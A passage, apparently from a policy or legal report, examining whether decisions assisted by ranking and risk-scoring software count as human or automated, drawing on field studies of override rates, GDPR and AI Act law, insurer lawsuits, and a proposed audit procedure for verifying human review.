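Suppose instead that the employer hides the ranks from the recruiter but still sends her only the top 50 applications. For the other 950, both D(1) and D(0) are rejections, so the measured influence on them is zero. We should compare the process with one that doesn't use the ranking at all, such as giving the recruiter 50 applications chosen at random.

Even then, the ranking's influence looks small if we count who gets a job. With only five posts, at most five people lose a job because of the ranking and at most five others gain one, so it changes at most 10 outcomes out of 1,000, or 1%. If we count whose application a person reads, the ranking changes the outcome for about 95 people on average. The choice of outcome matters here as much as the choice of process did in Baum and Laux's classification. For Article 22, whether a person reads the application seems the better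 outcome to count, since an applicant can reasonably want a human to consider her even if she probably won't get the job.

### Advice that changes outcomes

Even if we have chosen the right comparison and found a large influence, we can't conclude that the recommendation was the decision. A loan officer in the second office might take her files to an experienced colleague instead of the tool, and his advice might change 300 outcomes out of 1,000. Most people would still say the officer decided. She asked for the advice, could make him explain it, and could compare it with what she knew about the applicant.

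If the officer always does what her colleague suggests, he is arguably the one deciding, and Aghion and Tirole's term for this would be real authority. But that is a claim about how she uses the advice, which the number of changed outcomes doesn't reveal. An officer who is persuaded by a good argument and one who gives in without listening can have the same D(1) and D(0) in every file.

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams, calls human approval substantive only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks, and has real power to override or escalate the recommendation. The officer can do all this with a colleague who explains his reasoning, but would find it much harder with a tool that shows her only a number. On this view, whether a recommendation is advice or a decision depends on what the adviser lets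 her examine, and good software could in principle meet the standard.

Treating influence as decisive would also give odd results for useful tools. When staff check and correct the errors a tool spots, the tool changes many outcomes, unlike one so poor that everyone ignores it. An influence test would therefore locate the decision in the useful tool's output, even though the staff using it may be doing their jobs better.

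Measuring influence by changed outcomes can also miss decisions that software made alone. Suppose a bank replaces a careful loan officer with software that happens to reach the same outcome she would have reached in every case. The switch changes no outcomes, so by this measure the software has no influence. Yet every applicant it refuses has received a solely automated decision, and none of them could have known that a person would have refused them too.

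## How often do people depart from what software recommends?

The *override rate*, the share of cases in which a person's final act departs from the recommendation, varies widely. Polish job counsellors changed fewer than 1 in 100 of the profiles a computer assigned, while judges in Virginia did not follow more than half of one kind of recommendation. These rates alone don't measure how much the software influenced people, so the most useful studies compare what people do with and without the recommendation.

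The field data come from courts, the police and public agencies, and all date from before 2020. They cover only cases that a person handled. In the hiring example, similar data would include the 50 applications the recruiter reads but not the other 950.

### The randomised trial in Dane County

The software in the Dane County bail trial was the Public Safety Assessment. It uses an arrested person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return to court.

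In the trial described by Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, a court employee numbered the cases in order of arrival. Only in even-numbered cases did the judge receive a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes added information. The judge was free to ignore the recommendation. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the analysis covers 1,891 cases from its first 12 months.

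Without the printout, the judge released 705 of 943 people on a signature (about 75%), compared with 705 of 948 (about 74%) with it. Imai and colleagues concluded that the printout had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

Ben-Michael and colleagues later compared each decision with what the tool recommended in that case. The judge departed from the tool in 30.1% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in 24.5% after seeing it. The difference of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be chance. Their counts, rearranged here, explain why the totals hardly moved:

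| What the tool recommended | Judge required bail without seeing the recommendation | Judge required bail after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Release | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |

The recommendation seems to have made the judge stricter with the people it rated risky and more lenient with the rest, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

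Still, the judge decided most of these cases in any ordinary sense. The judge agreed with the tool in about 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation, so most of the 75.5% agreement when the judge saw it would have happened anyway. Someone who knew only the 75.5% figure would greatly overestimate the tool's influence. The trial doesn't show exactly how many outcomes the recommendation changed, for the reason the two-office example illustrated. The share was at least about 5.6%, but the figures alone would allow anything up to about 55%.

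In 162 of the 232 cases in which the judge saw the recommendation and departed from it, the tool had recommended bail and the judge released the person. The judge's departures were not simply stubbornness. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that always following the tool would generally have made them less accurate. In particular, the tool would have required bail from more people who would not have offended if released.

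These are interim results from one county. The judge saw the printout in about half of the cases and may have learned from it how to assess the others. If so, the trial understates the tool's influence. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate additional judges, and finds that the simulated judges' biases can shift the measured effect of showing a score. This is a reason not to expect the same 5.6 points in another courthouse.

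A laboratory experiment shows another kind of influence that override rates don't measure. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, asked participants to estimate how well various people had done on a maths test. Participants saw each person's age, gender and education, and an average score for similar people. When the average combined men and women, participants estimated on average that the women had done worse, although the women had actually done better. When the average covered only people of the same gender, the estimated gap was indistinguishable from zero. The results are preliminary, but in this experiment whoever chose what went into the average affected the estimates, even though participants were free to enter any number.

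### Judges in Virginia

Randomised trials in courts are rare, so researchers also look for rules that happen to create a similar comparison. Virginia's courts began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s. Non-violent offenders who scored below a cut-off were recommended for diversion, meaning a sentence without jail or prison, but the judge made the final decision.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it. The two groups had almost the same risk scores, so a jump in sentences at the cut-off should come from the recommendation. Defendants just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

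Yet judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion. So a recommendation that people usually reject can still change many outcomes. As in Dane County, the totals did not show the changes. After the courts adopted the tool, the share of non-violent offenders sent to jail or prison stayed the same, because lighter sentences for low-scoring defendants offset heavier sentences for high-scoring ones. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

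The judges tended to depart from the recommendations in favor of young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. In a simulation in which judges always followed the recommendations, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. The actual increase was 4 points, so the judges largely decided for themselves how to treat young offenders. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) take such systematic departures to suggest that judges had objectives that were not built into the tool.

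Judges didn't always use their freedom to depart from the software's recommendations well. They were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. A person who departs from a recommendation is exercising judgment, but may make a worse decision than the one the software recommended.

Virginia also had a tool for sex offenders, which could only recommend longer sentences for those with high scores, but sentences for sex offenders fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest this may be because a low score protected judges politically if someone they had treated leniently reoffended. If so, the score made it safer for judges to act on a preference for leniency they already had, without changing their minds about the defendant.

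### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

None of this shows whether people notice when the software is wrong, but a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers examine that question in real cases.

Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would have to leave home, the screen also showed a "mandatory" flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. For some time, a fault fed the tool wrong data, often zeros in place of real entries, which made some scores too low and others too high.

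De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those that staff were legally required to investigate, and later recalculated the scores with corrected data. Before the tool arrived, staff investigated 58% of the reports it would have flagged, and afterwards 71%. The overall share of reports they investigated stayed at around 45%, probably because the county could not afford more, so here too the tool changed which cases staff selected but not how many. A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a trial, but the rise came in the month the tool arrived, and the researchers knew of no other change at that time.

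Staff investigated 66% of the reports that showed a mandatory flag, so they overrode about a third of the flags, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. They investigated 57% of the reports that showed the flag only because of the fault. They were better still at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others.

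The decisions of the social workers who then visited the families are a partial check on these choices. Among investigated reports in the same range of scores, they opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest. So the hotline staff seem to have recognised serious cases that the tool had scored too low.

The result for wrongly flagged reports is more ambiguous. Staff investigated 57% of them, well above the overall rate of 45%, which could mean that the flag swayed their decisions. But many of the errors were small, so a wrongly flagged report may often have been almost serious enough to deserve the flag. The fault was an accident, not an experiment, so De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why staff did so well. They think it helped that staff had heard the call, could look up the correct records themselves and had done the job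 before the tool existed. It is not known whether people hired later would do as well.

### Override rates in Poland and Spain

The lowest rates of departure come from administrative systems where nobody measured what staff would have decided without the software. In 2014 Poland's job centres began using a tool that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, each with access to different kinds of help. About a third of people fell into the third profile, which in practice gave most of them no help. A counsellor interviewed each person and entered the answers, the software calculated a profile, and the counsellor could then change it.

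Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report a ministry figure from 2015 that counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. Almost half of counsellors (49.3%) had done so at least once. Counsellors had an average of 234 unemployed people each in 2014. If counsellors with that many cases had each changed profiles at random at the average rate, about 74% would have changed at least one, so the changes seem to have been concentrated among some of the staff. This fits with AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, which describes the computer as the ultimate decision-maker in many areas and as only part of a wider assessment in others.

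Counsellors had reasons not to change a profile. They had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch adds that they lacked time and feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned the change. In December 2014 an interview took 5.2 minutes on average, and in 2015 most took four minutes or less.

Counsellors probably did not accept the profiles out of admiration for the tool. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. The state audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Poland is therefore a better example of deference than the 0.58% alone would make it, because staff kept approving the output of a tool that many of them had a low opinion of.

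However, the figure also leaves out much of what the counsellors decided. The questionnaire offered 22 possible obstacles to finding work, and homelessness wasn't among them. For homeless people, some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or a lack of job-search skills. Others made sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automated scoring produced. Counsellors also skipped questions when they thought they knew the answer, and the unemployed person couldn't see what they had ticked.

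A counsellor could therefore influence the profile without overriding it. The British regulator's draft guidance doesn't count entering data as human involvement, which is sensible for someone who copies a date of birth. But a counsellor who chooses answers with a particular outcome in mind is arguably part of the decision. That involvement still doesn't help the affected person much, because she can't contest a choice she didn't see.

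In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the tool used, and the government decided to abolish the tool. It was in use until 2019, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020).

Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to help protect victims of domestic violence. Officers ask a woman a series of questions, and the software estimates her risk of further abuse, from none to extreme. Her level of police protection depends on the result. Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases, and concludes that the system decides which protection she gets.

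AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the 95% figure to a 2014 study. Both organisations describe a power to raise the score, but neither mentions a power to lower it. If officers could only raise it, the 95% includes every case in which an officer thought the score was too high.

Eticas's conclusion may be correct, but the override rate doesn't establish it. We would need to know, for instance, how officers assess women when they don't see the score. The Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the system in January 2025 after questions about its effectiveness (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025), so we can't assume that the 95% describes the current version.

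### What makes people defer

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error that automation bias produces. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the software didn't flag it, and pilots in highly automated cockpits are a standard example. They make errors of commission when they act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is to ignore a useful tool after seeing it make mistakes.

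De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise older research on automation bias, where people rely too much on software, and algorithm aversion, where they rely on it too little. Time pressure and complex tasks may increase overreliance. People rely more on a system when they believe or observe that it is accurate, and less after they repeatedly see it make the same mistake. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where there is a fact to discover, such as whether a machine has failed. They have mostly found aversion in predictions about the future, such as who will reoffend. The judges in Virginia and Dane County were using predictions, which may partly explain why they departed from the recommendations so often.

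The cost of departing from a recommendation probably matters too, but it can't explain all of the differences:

| Setting | What departing required | How often people departed |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, diversion of non-violent offenders | The judge's own choice | More than 50% |
| Allegheny County, mandatory flags | A supervisor's approval | 34% |
| Dane County, bail | The judge's own choice | 24.5% |
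| Spain, risk of domestic violence | Raising the score by hand | 5% |
| Poland, profiles of unemployed people | A typed justification, which the system recorded | 0.58% |

Hotline staff in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the flags, which seems a higher barrier than the typed justification Polish counsellors needed to change a profile. Yet the hotline staff departed far more often. The settings differ in too many ways for the table to show why. One possible reason is that the hotline staff had their own information about each case, while the counsellors had only a few minutes and a questionnaire, and so may have had little to write in a justification.

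Deference also depends on what people have to answer for. Earlier experiments that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found that accountability to others reduced automation bias. In Poland, fear of supervisors seems to have increased deference, probably because counsellors had to justify only the changes they made. They could accept a bad profile without explanation, so the safest course was to accept every profile. An employer could avoid this by making the recruiter give a reason for every rejection, including those the software recommended.

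Much of this is outside the control of the company that builds the software. The company can put a warning about automation bias on the screen, but the employer decides how many applications a recruiter must read in an hour. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that this duty falls on the provider although some causes of the bias lie in the deployer's organisation or in the individual. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish tool, finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all affect whether staff can oversee a system.

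Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that automation bias is hard to prove in a particular case, because there is often no agreed correct outcome to compare the decision with. The faulty scores in Allegheny County were an unusual case in which something close to a correct outcome was available.

These studies don't show whether people defer less if they form their own view before seeing the recommendation. The Dane County trial varied whether the judge saw the recommendation, but not when, and the other field studies varied neither. Colorado's proposed rules would let an employer rely on a judgment the recruiter recorded before seeing the software's output. Such a record would at least show what the recruiter thought beforehand.

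### Tools that give reasons

The tools in the field studies produced scores, levels or categories. A language model can also write a paragraph explaining why an applicant is unsuitable, and we can't assume that people would override it about as often as they overrode those tools. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that if the tool in Allegheny County had displayed the data behind its scores, staff might have noticed the fault sooner. But staff might also have trusted the display and stopped looking at the original records, and then they would have missed more of the serious cases that the tool had underrated.

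The same could happen in the hiring example. A recruiter who sees only that an applicant ranks 30th has to open his application to learn anything about him. If the software adds a fluent summary of his weaknesses, she may feel she has already read the application. She could then override the ranking less often, even if it was no better than before.

With AI agents, the usual measure would be how often users approve an agent's proposed actions. A high approval rate would be even harder to interpret than the Polish figure, because most of an agent's steps may be harmless. A manager who approves 199 file searches and one batch of rejection emails has approved 100% of the agent's actions. To find out whether she reviewed anything, we would have to look separately at how she handled the emails, preferably with a batch that contained a mistake.

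## How can an outsider establish where a decision was made?

The applicant in 700th place receives an email saying that the employer has chosen other candidates. If she asks whether software rejected her, the employer replies that a manager made the decision. She can't check this, because the ranking, the cut-off and the list of files the recruiter opened are on the employer's computers.

Laux and Ruschemeier write, in passing and without supporting cases, that proving from outside that a human actually made a decision is "almost impossible". This is plainly right for an applicant who has only the rejection email, but less convincing once she, a regulator or a court obtains records. If the access log shows that nobody opened her file, nobody reviewed it, but an entry showing that the recruiter opened it doesn't establish whether the recruiter thought about it. Records can therefore often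 disprove human review, which is enough for the 950 people below the cut-off, but they can seldom prove it.

Laux and Ruschemeier accept that records help, and suggest that experts could check the time stamps on decisions for signs that reviewers weren't paying attention. But they warn that a single decision will rarely reveal automation bias, and that re-running a process as an experiment after a dispute would probably cost too much.

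### The right of access after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

Article 15 of the GDPR lets anyone ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. If the organisation takes automated decisions covered by Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading judgment on this phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

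A mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming that its method was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which didn't let her understand her score.

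That judgment was final, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, thought the agency had already told CK enough. She challenged the city's decision in the Vienna administrative court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought CK needed the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check these, the agency would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

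The Vienna court had reason to want such a check. The agency gave CK information, including a score, indicating that her credit was very good, yet the operator had refused her on the basis of the agency's assessment. The agency might have explained a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

The Court of Justice held that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not readily understand either. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the score the agency gave her differed from the one behind the refusal, the agency had to explain the difference. An organisation that relies on trade secrets must show the material to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person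 may see. Austria could not keep its rule that trade secrets generally exclude access.

A similar explanation would help the applicant in 700th place. If the employer told her that two more years of experience would have moved her up to 400th, she would learn that a ranking existed and that the extra experience would not have got her application read. But she has a right to the explanation only if there was an automated decision. The employer denies that there was, and she would need the explanation to show that the employer is wrong.

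The applicant can get around part of this problem by asking for her rank. The Court treated CK's credit profile as personal data that CK could ask to see, and the basic right to one's data doesn't depend on Article 22. The cut-off is harder to obtain because it isn't clearly data about the applicant. A data protection authority can go further, since the GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs for its work, which would include access logs. All of this is slow; in CK's case, the Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the agency had lost in the Austrian court.

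### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require some records that organisations may not keep now. High-risk systems, which include software that ranks job applicants, must be able to log events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for recruitment, credit scoring and the other listed uses.

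The logs may not show the applicant where the decision was made. The Act requires logs to identify the people who verified a result, but only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. A recruitment log must help to trace risks and monitor the system. An employer could argue that it meets this requirement by recording when the software ranked the 1,000 applications, without recording which ones the recruiter opened. The six-month retention period may also be too short for someone who learns about the ranking a year later.

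The right to an explanation in Article 86 comes closer, because it covers the software's role. But the deployer writes the explanation, and an employer could again answer by describing the manager's choice. The right applies to the same high-risk systems, so applicants probably can't rely on it before December 2027 either.

Laux and Ruschemeier add that an organisation can comply with the Act's rules on human oversight and still make a decision that counts as automated under Article 22. A lender may train its staff well and warn them about automation bias, but they may still let the score determine the outcome. The lender's training records would help show that staff could have reviewed the score, but not that they did.

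### Who has to prove what?

The missing records matter less if the organisation has to prove that a person decided. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they comply with its basic principles, but it doesn't specify how much evidence of human review they need. The Amsterdam court in the Uber case and the Bayreuth court in the credit-score case both counted missing evidence against the company, but neither judgment binds courts elsewhere. A claimant seeking damages must still prove a breach of the GDPR and the harm it caused.

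In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that EU discrimination law gives a rejected applicant no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else. But if the employer refuses to disclose anything, a national court may count the refusal among the facts that suggest discrimination. Courts could treat an employer's refusal to disclose its access logs in the same way, although Article 22 of the GDPR contains no such rule.

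In the United States, the person who sues generally has to prove the case, but can obtain the other side's documents through a procedure called discovery. Two lawsuits against health insurers show how much discovery can produce and how long it takes.

### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 ProPublica reported on PxDx (“procedure-to-diagnosis”), a system Cigna used to review claims for payment. According to Bloomberg Government's summary of the report, *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*, Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, and its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 denials would take 100 hours. Courthouse News, also citing ProPublica, reports that one doctor denied up to 60,000 claims a month, which would take 20 hours at the same speed.

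Patients sued in California that July. Both sides summarise their cases in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). The patients allege that doctors rubber-stamped denials in batches, although California law requires licensed physicians to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. Cigna replies that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It says PxDx speeds up approvals and picks out claims whose diagnosis codes or other details don't meet Cigna's coverage policies. It says a doctor then looks at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

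If the figure is right, we can infer more from it about the whole set of claims than about any single one. A doctor who spent a minute on 2 claims out of every 100 and no time on the other 98 would also average 1.2 seconds per claim. However the time was distributed, at most 12% of the claims can have received ten seconds or more.

Cigna's better defence is that a doctor had little to read. If the policy lists the diagnoses that justify a test, checking a claim may mean comparing two codes. People would then have made the important judgment when they wrote the policy, much as Kalev and Vranjanin argue about fixed rules. But this defence wouldn't show that a physician had considered whether a particular patient needed the test, which the patients say the law requires.

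In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue. At that stage he had to decide only whether the allegations were plausible. He also dismissed three of the six plaintiffs. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, he accepted that they lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, after Cigna filed a sworn statement from one of its doctors. So the court relied on information from Cigna even to establish whether the software had processed a patient's claim.

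By 24 August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and its witnesses had begun to testify, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask to represent other patients. Three years after the lawsuit began, no court had determined how long Cigna's doctors spent on a claim.

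### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, by a critic of the insurers, describes how nH Predict, the tool at issue in the lawsuit, compares a patient with about six million others to estimate how many days of care he should need. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the company used the tool to deny coverage and overrode doctors' judgments. UnitedHealth has said publicly that the tool guides care planning and doesn't make coverage decisions.

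The complaint's best-known figure, an alleged "90% error rate", is the approximate share of denials that the plaintiffs say were reversed when patients appealed. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 patients, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, which is little evidence about the other 99,800. A reversal also suggests that a denial was wrong, but not that software made it. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that federal investigators found that 97% of appealed denials processed by naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the tool, were reversed. But about 95% of appealed denials of skilled-nursing stays generally were reversed, so the high rate isn't evidence of a problem specific to this tool.

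A reported internal target would be better evidence. According to the same article, naviHealth's documents set a goal for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to each patient, staff had almost no authority to depart from the tool, but if they applied it to an average over many patients, staff could offset a longer stay with a shorter one. The documents alone may not show how managers applied the target, so testimony from staff would help.

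According to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), Judge Tunheim found that federal law displaced several of the claims but let the insurance contract claims proceed. The plaintiffs argue that the contract documents promised decisions by clinical staff and physicians. If so, the court may have to determine who or what made the decisions before it can rule on whether UnitedHealth broke the contract.

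The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, granted at least part of the plaintiffs' request for documents in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to name their experts on whether the case can cover other patients. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) shows that the parties were still arguing in August over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. The allegations about the tool remain unproven.

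### Chinook in the Canadian courts

Canada's immigration department uses Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that shows details of many applications on one screen and helps officers write refusal notes from standard wording. The department says Chinook doesn't use AI or make decisions, but several applicants have argued in court that it decided their cases.

In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an Iranian applicant for a work permit made this argument and lost. The Federal Court found on the evidence that a visa officer had made the decision. It added that its task was to assess whether the decision was reasonable on the record, regardless of any part AI had played.

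This approach helps applicants because the court can set the refusal aside if the notes don't address important evidence, without working out who or what produced the notes. But it also makes it easy for the department to show that a person decided. The court can't tell from an officer's name on the file whether the officer opened the application or only read one row of a spreadsheet. The working spreadsheets would have been the best evidence of what an officer had on the screen, but the department treats them as temporary and keeps only the notes that officers transfer to its main system.

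### A procedure for auditors

The following procedure is this report's own synthesis, and no court or regulator has endorsed it. It is for an auditor with access to the deployer's systems, such as a regulator or a court-appointed expert.

1. **Map every step**, from receiving the data to the moment the outcome takes effect. Use the software's settings and logs as well as the written policy, since staff may work differently from the policy.
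2. **Mark where people or options drop out**, and count them. Include cut-offs, automatic filters and options that the software never displays.
3. **Identify who could have changed each outcome** before it took effect, and reconstruct what that person saw. Check whether anyone has ever used the power and what happened to them afterwards.
4. **Compare review time with the length of the file.** Look at each case or small group, because an average can hide files that nobody read.
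5. **Have people judge a sample of cases without the recommendation.** Choose the cases at random, include some that the software eliminated, and compare the results with cases in which reviewers saw the recommendation.
6. **State the location separately for each group** of affected people, with the evidence for each.

In the hiring example, the first two steps already locate the decision for most applicants. The auditor finds that the personnel department set the cut-off at 50, and finds no record that anyone opened the other 950 applications before the rejections went out. In the third step, the auditor confirms that the recruiter could have searched for a low-ranked applicant but had no reason to.

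Suppose the log shows that the recruiter spent 12 minutes on each of the first 20 shortlisted applications and two minutes on each of the other 30, including the one in 30th place. A typical application has 1,500 words, which takes about six minutes to read at 250 words a minute. She spent 300 minutes on all 50, an average of six minutes each. The average hides the 30 applications she spent too little time on to read in full at that speed.

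The recruiter might notice within two minutes that someone lacks a required licence, so the auditor moves on to the fifth step. For several hiring rounds, the employer hides the ranks of a random half of the shortlisted applications from the recruiter and shuffles their order. Among applicants ranked 21st to 50th, she recommends 20 out of 300 to the manager when she sees the ranks and 90 out of 300 when she doesn't. Seeing the ranks therefore changed her recommendation for at least about 23% of these applicants. One round with 30 such applicants would have been too small to show this reliably.

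The auditor can now report where the decision was made for each of three groups. For the 950, the personnel department decided how many people to exclude and the software determined which ones, without anyone considering them individually. For the first 20, the recruiter and the manager probably decided. For the 30 in between, the recruiter made the final choice, but the ranking determined a substantial share of the outcomes. The auditor can't say whether it determined the outcome for the applicant in 30th place.

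### What records can't prove

Each kind of record leaves something out, and a deployer that expects an audit can produce records that look better than the review was.

| Record | What it can't prove | How a deployer could make it look like review |
|---|---|---|
| Time stamps | That anyone was reading while the file was open | Stop reviewers from closing a file for two minutes |
| Log of opened documents | That the reviewer understood them or gave them any weight | Open every document automatically with the file |
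| Written reasons | That the reasons came before the choice | Have a language model draft individual reasons for the reviewer to sign |
| Override rate | How far the recommendation influenced people | Ask staff to override a few recommendations in unimportant cases |
| Training records and job descriptions | That the reviewer used her knowledge or authority | Write a generous job description and set a daily quota that leaves no time to use it |
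| Reviewer's view, recorded before she saw the recommendation | That she formed it carefully | Tell her the rank informally first |
| Explanation to the affected person | That it describes the calculation the organisation actually used | Explain a simpler model than the one in use |

Some of these tricks leave traces. If a log shows a recruiter spending ten minutes on each of 50 files, the total is more than eight hours. An auditor can compare that total with the recruiter's working day and check whether the recorded periods overlap. Similar phrases in hundreds of supposedly individual reasons suggest a template, although a language model can vary the wording. Automatic records are usually harder to alter afterwards than forms that staff fill in, but the deployer still chooses what the computer records.

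Test files can get around part of this problem. An auditor could add invented applications in which the software's summary omits an important qualification that appears in the CV. If the recruiter misses the qualification in 18 of 20 such files, the auditor has good evidence that she relies on the summaries, even if her time stamps and written reasons are in order. If she finds it in all 20, she can evidently check the software's work. She may have guessed that she was being tested, though, so the auditor should add the files over several months without announcing the dates.
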